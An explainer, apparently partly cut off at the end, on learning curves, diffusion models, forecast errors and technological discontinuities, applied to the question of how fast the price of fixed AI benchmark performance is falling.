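# Do AI and Robotics Improve and Spread Like Earlier Technologies?

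## What are learning curves, diffusion curves and growth regimes?

Technology changes as people invent products and methods, improve them, and adopt them. Economists and engineers have looked for numerical regularities in this process since at least 1936, when the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright published a study of the cost of building aeroplanes. They have found a few that recur across very different products. Many goods get cheaper at a steady pace as factories make more of them. New products tend to win few buyers at first, then a great many, then few again once most of the people who want one have one. Whole economies have also grown for generations at roughly the same rate. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics are so recent that it is still unclear which of these regularities they share.

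The regularities concern different quantities, which are easy to confuse. Improvement is a change in the technology itself. Diffusion, or spread, is a change in how many people, firms or countries use it. Economic growth is a change in the economy's total output. A technology can improve without spreading. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 as much more pleasant to use than the QWERTY layout, whose inventor had arranged the letters to slow typists down and keep early typewriters from jamming. Almost nobody switched, even after computers had eliminated the jams.

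Improvement also comes in two kinds. The cost of a given capability can fall, as when a phone maker sells last year's phone at half the price, or the best available capability can grow, as when it sells a better phone at the old price. The two can happen at different rates.

### Wright's law

A learning curve, also called an experience curve, is the relation between a product's unit cost and the total amount ever produced. Wright's law is a claim about the shape of that curve: unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, keep the data and the hypothesis apart on purpose, and the habit is a good one, since any product with a production history has a learning curve but not every product obeys the law. As a formula:

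cost = a × (cumulative output)^ω

Here, a is the cost of the first unit, and ω (omega) is a negative number that determines how steeply cost falls. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula gives a straight line with slope ω.

Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20%. Then 2^ω must equal 0.8, which makes ω about −0.32. A factory whose thousandth unit cost $100 makes its two-thousandth for $80, its four-thousandth for $64 and its eight-thousandth for about $51. Each doubling brings the same percentage reduction but requires making as many units as all previous production combined. How fast cost falls over time therefore depends on how fast output accumulates. If cumulative output doubles every two years, cost is multiplied by √0.8 each year, a fall of about 11%.

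The 20% figure is realistic. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that the price of solar panels fell by that much with each doubling for more than four decades. Engineers usually call this percentage the learning rate, but that term has another meaning in machine learning, so "cost reduction per doubling" avoids confusion.

According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright thought cost fell as output accumulated because workers got used to the manufacturing process and had better tools. He considered only aeroplanes of a fixed design, not new and better ones. Later writers add a feedback loop, in which people find new uses for a cheaper product, which raises production and lowers the cost again. The loop is plausible, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. If people buy more of something because it has become cheap, output will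 rise as cost falls even if nobody learned anything from producing it.

### The generalised Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most advanced chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe how researchers then stretched his observation to cover technologies in general. The generalised Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost or performance improves by a constant percentage per year. For cost:

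cost = B × e^(−mt)

B is the initial cost, t is time in years and m is the yearly rate of decline. The formula does not include production. The rate can be very different from that of computer chips. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) finds that many technologies get cheaper exponentially, each at its own rate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) lists beer production and offshore gas pipelines among those whose costs fall slowly.

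The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice, even though Wright's law relates falling costs to production and the generalised Moore's law relates them to the passage of time. If cumulative output grows by a constant percentage a year, Wright's law implies that cost falls by a constant percentage a year, which is the generalised Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) state the link in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* as an equation in which the yearly change in the logarithm of cost equals ω times the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative output. In the example above, that is −0.32 × 0.35, or about −0.11.

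The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of output changes. If demand surges and cumulative output starts doubling every year instead of every two, cost falls 20% a year under Wright's law but still 11% a year under the generalised Moore's law. If production stops, cost stays the same under Wright's law but keeps falling under Moore's. A government that subsidises a technology to make it cheaper is therefore relying on Wright's law, and on production being the cause of the fall in cost. Researchers have tested both laws by hindcasting, which means applying them to past data and checking the forecasts against what happened next.

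Both formulas also assume that a "unit" stays the same, but it often changes. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from its stand-alone ancestor, and that no single number captures a computer's speed, storage, size and cost. McNerney and colleagues warn that an extrapolation may hold only while the product faces fixed performance criteria. They give the example of the Ford Model T, which followed Wright's law well until Ford stopped making it in 1927. Ford's later models performed better and cost more, so the Model T's trend could no longer be used to predict what a Ford would cost. Coal-fired power stations got cheaper to build until about 1970 and then more expensive, at least partly because they now had to control their pollution.

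AI would follow Wright's law if the cost of a fixed capability, such as translating a page to a given standard, fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. It would follow the generalised Moore's law if that cost fell by a steady percentage each year. Even a very fast fall could fit either law. At the solar panel rate of 20% per doubling, a technology whose cumulative output doubled every three months would get 59% cheaper in a year and still be on an ordinary learning curve. AI would depart from Wright's law if the percentage reduction per doubling kept growing or faded away, and from the generalised Moore's law if the yearly percentage did so.

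### How technologies spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people, firms or countries that could use it. The number of users over time usually traces an S-curve: slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off at a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic curve:

users at time t = L / (1 + c × e^(−bt))

L is the ceiling, b sets the speed and c shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The percentage growth rate equals b multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unfilled. It is almost b when 1% of eventual users have adopted the technology, and half of b when 50% have. New users arrive fastest at that halfway point.

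Forecasters fit S-curves to both adoption and performance, which causes much confusion. The review by Tsai and colleagues covers S-curves of technical performance and deliberately leaves out studies of adoption. A product can run out of new users while it is still improving, so an S-curve in one measure is no evidence of an S-curve in the other.

The logistic curve describes a shape without giving a reason for it. Frank Bass supplied one in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which he tested on sales of eleven household goods. His assumption was that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. The Bass model is:

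dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and dF/dt is the speed at which that share is rising. The remaining share is 1 − F, and p + qF is the chance per year that each remaining person will adopt. The constant p represents outside influence, such as advertising or news coverage, which affects everyone equally no matter how many have adopted. The term qF represents imitation, through word of mouth or seeing a neighbour use the technology, and it starts at zero and grows with the number of users.

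The usual textbook values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. At launch, a potential adopter has a 3% chance per year of adopting. Once half the market has adopted, each remaining person has a 22% chance per year. New adoption peaks when the growing effect of imitation no longer makes up for the falling number of people left to adopt. Langrené and colleagues give the time of this peak as ln(q/p)/(p + q). For these values, it comes about 6.2 years after launch, when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted. After ten years, 81% have.

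Those values are averages, and the averages vary. The marketing notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* report means for p from 0.0007 to 0.03. With the low figure in the same formula and q unchanged, the peak moves from six years after launch to more than sixteen. If q is smaller than p, the curve is not S-shaped, because sales are highest on release and decline from then on. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, associate this pattern with blockbuster films.

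Lilien and colleagues warn that most past data describe products that succeeded, so a forecaster who borrows p and q from them will expect anything to succeed. The basic model treats the ceiling on adoption as fixed, although a falling price can raise it. It also treats adoption as yes-or-no and leaves out how much adopters use a technology, so someone who tries a chatbot once counts the same as a firm that runs one all day.

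A good fit also does not prove that people imitated one another. *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, a meta-analysis co-written by Stremersch, notes that S-curves can also arise because people differ in their readiness to adopt. For example, if a product's price fell steadily, a few rich households could afford it first, then the large middle-income group, and then the poor. Sales would follow an S-curve even if nobody copied anyone else.

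AI would fit the historical pattern of diffusion only if its user numbers both followed an S-curve and rose at a speed within the range of earlier technologies.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

A logistic curve is almost exactly exponential while it is far below its ceiling, because its growth rate has barely begun to drop. We can compare three possible futures for a product that has one million users and at first doubles that number every year.

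| Millions of users after | Ceiling of 100 million | Ceiling of 1 billion | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 years | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 years | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 years | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

At year three, the two curves differ by only 6%, even though one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other. An ordinary error in counting users could be that large. By year ten the curves are easy to tell apart, but a forecast is of little use by then.

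*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) shows how long forecasters must wait to estimate the ceiling of a diffusion curve. Any short stretch of the curve would be enough if the data were perfect, but individual decisions add randomness. The paper proves that an unbiased estimate of the final number of adopters, N, therefore needs on the order of N^(2/3) adoptions before it can be accurate. For a product that will end up with a million users, that means roughly ten thousand adoptions, or 1% of the market. Growth by imitation is exponential, so reaching ten thousand users takes about two-thirds as long as reaching a million. As a result, where imitation drives adoption almost entirely, nobody can accurately estimate the ceiling until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoption. The wait is shorter where outside influence plays a larger role.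 The speed of imitation is much easier to estimate, so forecasters can learn from early data how fast a product is spreading well before they can learn how far it will spread.

Forecasters can get round this by using knowledge from outside the curve. Lilien and colleagues advise firms to estimate the size of the market separately, for instance by asking people whether they intend to buy. The number of users always has an upper bound, if only the number of people alive. A ceiling on performance is harder to estimate, because there is often nothing comparable to count.

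### Growth regimes

A growth regime is a long period in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate. It ends when growth shifts to a different rate and stays there.

An important new technology does not necessarily start a new growth regime. Technological change is the usual explanation for why output per person keeps rising, so a steady growth rate already includes the effects of a stream of inventions, and a large one may only keep the rate from falling. At 3% a year, world output doubles about every 23 years. If AI raised output the way earlier technologies did, the doubling time would stay close to that. A new regime would require a lasting jump in the growth rate, for example to 30% a year, at which output would double in less than three years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that such jumps have happened before, between what he calls growth modes.

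### A few AI terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. In training, a computer adjusts those numbers by working through examples, and the total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called training computation. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes, and companies commonly charge by the token. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

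These measures do not all belong to the same curve. The price of a token looks like a unit cost, but a token from a better model is a different product, as was true of transistors. The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score is closer to what Wright had in mind. The score is a poor guide to whether capability is levelling off because it cannot pass 100%, so it would flatten even if the underlying ability grew without limit. Time horizons have no such maximum. For robots, the natural unit is the machine, and the fixed capability is a physical job, such as moving a given load at a given speed.

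## How regular has past technological progress been?

Wright's evidence came from aircraft factories. *Learning and Experience Curves*, a review of the early literature, reports that the time needed to assemble a new type of aircraft typically fell by 20% each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, the hundredth airframe takes less than a quarter as long to assemble as the first. Manufacturers in other industries found similar curves and used them to negotiate contracts and control costs. They also found that assembly times sometimes stopped falling, or fell at different rates at different sites.

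Lafond and colleagues think the 20% figure depends a good deal on which early examples people happened to study. Engineers still use Wright's formula, even for products with almost no production history. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion power stations. Whether this is sensible depends on how well the formula has predicted the costs of other products.

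### Tests on past data

Nagy and colleagues ran the first large comparison of Wright's law with competing formulas. They collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula only to earlier data and used it to predict later costs.

Besides Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law, they tested Goddard's law, in which cost depends only on how much factories make per year. This would be correct if all savings came from economies of scale rather than experience. They also tested Wright's law with a one-year delay and two formulas that combined simpler ones.

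Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by the generalised Moore's law. Goddard's law was only moderately worse over short horizons, so economies of scale probably account for part of what looks like learning. A formula that combined Wright's law with Moore's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. Overall, the choice of law mattered little, since forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

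Farmer and Lafond tested only the generalised Moore's law, on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of costs, or five yearly changes. The usual method fits a trend line to all the data and treats each year's deviation from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed that deviations last. They used a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by the technology's usual amount plus a random shock. Their forecasts therefore start from the latest cost instead of the trend line.

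This model predicts how large forecast errors should be at each horizon, and the actual errors grew with the horizon as predicted. To match the size of the errors, though, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that an unusually good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. At long horizons, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast, but few of the data series were long enough to test this.

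Lafond and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on Wright's law, using 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than the generalised Moore's law, even though the team gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Why the two laws forecast almost equally well

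The two laws coincide when cumulative output grows at a steady rate. If the logarithm of cumulative output rises by r every year, Wright's law predicts that the logarithm of cost changes by ω × r every year. The generalised Moore's law also predicts a constant yearly change in the logarithm of cost.

The two laws give almost identical forecasts for solar panels. In Lafond and colleagues' data, ω is −0.38, which means costs fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative output. Cumulative output grew with r = 0.318, so it doubled about every 2.2 years. Multiplying the unrounded values of ω and r gives −0.1209. This is nearly the same as the yearly change in the logarithm of price measured without any production data, which was −0.1213, a fall of about 11% a year.

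Researchers had known the algebra since 1979. Nagy and colleagues added empirical evidence, finding that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every technology they examined. Cumulative output grows more steadily than annual production because it is a running total, so a single good or bad year changes it little. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this smoothing. If production grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative output fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of production.

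For Wright's law to beat Moore's clearly, production has to grow erratically. In most of the available data it does not.

### Does production cause the improvement?

The same smoothness makes it hard to find out why costs fall. If cumulative output rises by about the same percentage every year, it adds almost no information beyond the date. Research spending and general scientific knowledge also tend to rise over the same years. A statistician can fit a learning curve to such data but cannot tell how much costs would have fallen without the added production, and more data of the same kind would not help. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, credit the economist William Nordhaus with showing that this is a fundamental statistical problem.

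Causation can also run backwards, from lower prices to higher sales. Or production may matter indirectly, since a firm that expects to sell a lot has more reason to pay for research, which may then lower costs.

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, found 13 technologies that became much better or cheaper before anybody produced them commercially. The improvements came from deliberate research and development, through new materials, new manufacturing processes and smaller features. In a later article for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Funk wrote that new materials enabled most of the rapid gains. Production may still lead to improvements once it begins, and Funk and Magee leave open how much it contributes at that stage compared with research and development.

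Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, compared 28 areas of technology and found that performance rose exponentially with time in all of them. The number of patents, which they used as a measure of inventive effort, fit performance about as well as time did in fewer than half. In some areas, performance grew exponentially even though the number of patents did not. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while learning curves may suit a single design in a single factory, the case Wright studied. But patents are a poor measure of production, since a technology whose patenting has stalled may still be produced in large numbers. The results are therefore better evidence against a simple link between inventive effort and progress than against Wright's law.

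The best evidence that production does matter comes from the Second World War. The US government bought tanks and aircraft because it was at war, not because they had become cheap, so falling costs are largely ruled out as the cause of the rise in production. Production also rose and then fell, according to a seminar summary from INET Oxford, an economics research institute. This meant that annual output, cumulative output and time did not all move together, as they usually do. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used a large collection of wartime production records to separate their effects. They found that experience and outside technological progress lowered costs by roughly similar amounts.

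If the same split held for solar panels, production itself would have caused about 12 percentage points of the 23% fall in price that went with each doubling. A subsidy would still make panels cheaper, but by only about half as much as the learning curve suggests. Wartime factories worked under unusual pressure, so the true split for solar panels could easily be different. Still, production probably explains some of the improvement, but not all of it.

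### How wrong can a forecast be?

A forecaster who only wants to extrapolate does not need to know the cause. Farmer and Lafond's random walk gives a formula for the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ (tau) is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. (This m has nothing to do with the rate of decline in the generalised Moore's law.)

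The two terms in the brackets represent two sources of error. The τ term comes from random shocks, which will hit the price in each of the next τ years and add up. The τ²/m term comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the trend, which past shocks distorted. That error repeats every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the horizon, but it shrinks as the price history, m, gets longer.

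For solar panels K is about 0.15. With only five past yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the formula gives:

0.15² × (10 + 100/5) = 0.0225 × 30 = 0.675

The standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of price is the square root of 0.675, or about 0.82, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the price by e^0.82, or about 2.3. If the logarithm of price falls by 0.10 a year, a panel that costs $1 today should cost about $0.37 in ten years, but anything from $0.16 to $0.84 would be unsurprising. Roughly a third of outcomes would lie outside that range.

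Most of this error comes from the short history. With 33 past changes instead of five, the factor drops from 2.3 to 1.7. The simple formula also underestimates the error in two ways. First, it assumes that shocks in one year are unrelated to shocks in the next. If they carry over by the amount that best fits Farmer and Lafond's data, the factor rises from 2.3 to about 2.9. Second, it assumes that K is known. If K has to be estimated from the same five changes, the expected squared error doubles.

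Farmer and Lafond applied the fuller version to solar panels in 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. They expected the price to keep falling at roughly 10% a year, to about $0.15 in 2030. Even though the trend had lasted for 33 years, they still put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

Technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, K rose almost in proportion to the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond do not know why, though they suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return. For a technology whose cost falls by about 40% a year, their fitted line implies a K of about 0.4. With m = 5 and τ = 10, the simple formula then gives an error factor of about nine.

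### How much do rates differ?

Solar panels are neither the fastest nor the slowest case. The table converts some of Lafond and colleagues' estimates into percentages.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Time for cumulative output to double | Cost reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 45% | 1.1 years | 47% |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.2 years | 44% |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 0.8 years | 17% |
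| Solar panels | 11% | 2.2 years | 23% |
| Geothermal electricity | 5% | 13 years | 47% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 1.9 years | 5% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 7.5 years | 13% |

Hard disks and geothermal electricity have the same cost reduction per doubling of cumulative output. Hard disks got cheaper about nine times as fast because their cumulative output doubled about twelve times as often. The cumulative output of wind turbines grew slightly faster than that of solar panels, but wind turbine costs fell little with each doubling. A technology's cost can fall slowly because its output doubles rarely or because each doubling reduces the cost only a little, and you can't tell which from the yearly rate alone.

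The last column is less reliable than the second. Production records often begin after an industry does, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate its earlier output. This correction is large where production grows slowly, and it makes the reduction per doubling look bigger. Geothermal electricity is probably one of the products affected.

Some technologies show no downward trend in cost. Farmer and Lafond find that the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and is about what it was in 1890. Electricity from new US nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive over the period they cover. In contrast, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars.

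Rates of performance improvement vary just as widely. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives the measured range as 3.1% to 65% a year. Performance doubles in more than 22 years at the low end and in little more than one at the high end. To go beyond the few technologies that anyone has measured, Singh and colleagues sorted almost all US patents into 1,757 areas. They used how central each area's patents are in the patent citation network to estimate how fast the area improves. Evidence from 30 areas with known rates supported this method. Their estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8% a year, for network management software. Most of the fastest areas were software.

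There is reason for some caution about the top figure, which is more than three times the highest rate anybody had measured. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so there was little data to check the method's highest estimates against. Still, "the usual rate of technological progress" does not seem to be a meaningful quantity.

A single technology's rate of improvement can also change over time. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examined six long data series, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. It rejected a constant exponential rate for all six and found them consistent with doubling times that got shorter. *Measuring Moore's Law* instead describes a slowdown. The cost of making a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year while Moore's law held, and then prices for high-volume products such as memory chips began to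 fall more slowly. A constant rate is a decent approximation for a few decades, but it isn't guaranteed to continue.

Engineers have sometimes found S-curves in performance as well. Singh and colleagues think most of these curves describe a single component, firm or product generation. One design reaches its limits while another keeps the wider technology improving. Over a short period, noise can also make exponential improvement look like an S-curve.

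### What the datasets leave out

All three hindcasting studies used existing data, and people mostly collect data on technologies that succeed. Nagy and colleagues' database included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production figures, which excluded any product that failed after three years. Chemicals are heavily represented, largely because a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book about experience curves contained data on them.

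Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further, from 66 technologies to 53, by removing those whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they removed included crude oil, petrol, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. This is reasonable in a study of how improving technologies improve, but it means the results cannot show that technologies in general get cheaper. A forecaster also does not know whether a new technology will belong with the 53 they kept or the 13 they removed. Lafond and colleagues started from the same 53 and also required production to be growing, which favours the conditions under which the two laws agree.

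Bad data can make progress look more or less regular than it was. The dataset treats televisions as the same product throughout, although they improved enormously, and some series record prices while others record costs. Farmer and Lafond argue that such problems add noise, so forecasts would be more accurate with cleaner data. They are probably right, but cleaner data on the technologies that survived would still leave out those that failed.

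### How often did progress jump?

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend also want to know how often technologies leap far ahead of it. The research group AI Impacts looked for such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), which covered 38 historical trends, from building height to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the record has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The team counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. That judgement matters because a trend with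 a few scattered data points will show apparent jumps by chance.

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends. Some events caused jumps in several trends at once, so the 88 jumps came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
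- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of a short message
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing the ocean
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a bridge span
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in the altitude of man-made objects
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power per unit of weight
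- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7, in the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance.

The kind of measure made a large difference. AI Impacts uses "feature" to mean something desirable that is not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is close to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

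| What the trend measured | Trends | Jumps of over 10 years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

Several of the famous jumps look smaller when measured differently. The first transatlantic telegraph sent a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week, but a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. This helps to reconcile the jumps with the smooth cost curves in the hindcasting studies. A builder who cares enough about one feature can push it far beyond the trend by sacrificing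 others, but it is harder to do that with cost. The Germans, for example, built a gun that could hit Paris from 75 miles away but was too inaccurate to hit a target much smaller than a city.

Other jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year, but they could not affect the transatlantic speed record until one had the range to cross the ocean. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, the record jumped by about 16 years of aeroplane improvement at once, and they crossed about four times as fast as the quickest liners. Someone tracking both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

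The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extrapolates. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. The Royal Navy's ships fitted the hyperbola better, with the fixed date in the late 1860s. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

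AI Impacts acknowledges that its study overstates how common jumps are in general. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the team started from suggested cases of sudden progress and then searched for data around them. The study found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends, so that figure is best read as a loose upper limit for technologies as a whole. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. He guessed that perhaps a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

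Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, the old trend may not be much use for predicting progress after a jump.

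AI Impacts included two trends from AI and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, although that trend covered only two years. But measuring jumps in years of progress makes them hard to find when a technology improves quickly. If a measure doubles every year, ten years of progress is a factor of about a thousand, so an invention that improved it tenfold at once would be a jump of just over three years.

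## Is AI getting cheaper along a learning curve?

AI's closest equivalent to a classic cost curve is the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. To measure it, a researcher picks a benchmark and a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and records what that model costs to run.

The latest estimate comes from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026. Roodman tracked five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% for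 about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, which Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calls a roughly 725-fold decline. That is about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They took token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Then they fitted this equation:

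log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time, and the logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch up. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price at a constant score. The main sample leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since few customers would want it. Including those models reduces the yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold.

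How fast the price falls also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given level of performance fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the performance threshold. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimated that, for knowledge questions and basic arithmetic, the expected cost of one correct answer dropped sharply with the first models and then levelled off.

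Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at the whole market instead of just the cheapest models, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell by only about half each year over 2025 and 2026.

| Study | What it held constant | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Scores on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond score | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) |
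| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on software repair tasks | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | A correct answer, MATH-500 benchmark | 24.5-fold |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | A correct answer, 2024 competition mathematics | 3.2-fold |
| Zhu | Estimated capability, whole market | 2.1-fold |

The brackets give 90% confidence intervals. The interval for software repair is based on 13 data points and is wide enough to include a price rise.

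### What distorts the figures

Benchmark questions often leak into models' training data. This contamination lets a small, cheap model score above its real ability, so the price of a given level of ability seems to fall faster than it did. Zhu tested how much this matters by dropping the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, which is large next to the original estimate of 0.73. The trend can move this way because a price index depends on the gaps between models' scores as well as their ranking.

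Even without leaks, benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models. Companies often make these models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also calls the group's own 9-to-900-fold range poor evidence, partly because the analysis behind it left out the long outputs of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering.

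Those outputs matter because a customer pays for every token. If the price of a token halves but a task uses four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by pricing the whole benchmark run. Zhu finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than token prices fell. This is consistent with the steep falls in the table, because the old level of performance has become much cheaper, but a customer who switches to a model that reasons at length may pay as much as before.

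Finally, prices can fall without costs falling. Sceptics suspect AI companies of selling below cost to win customers. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold (2025)*, a blog post, compares this to a drug dealer giving away the first dose. Competition can also cut prices abruptly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. That cut equals more than seven months of decline at Roodman's average rate, and outsiders can't tell how much of it came from lower costs.

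Subsidies are unlikely to explain most of the decline, though. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices fall as fast as its costs, so a subsidy affects the trend only while the subsidized share of costs is changing. Going from charging five times cost to charging half of cost would lower the price tenfold, but only once, whereas a price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years.

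### Hardware, algorithms and margins

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into shrinking profit margins, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. To estimate the effect of margins, they compared all models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Many firms can offer the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If the price of performance falls faster across all models than among open-weight ones, the difference is probably due to shrinking margins. The researchers then divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices and attributed what remained to better algorithms.

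The three factors multiply to give the total:

| | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
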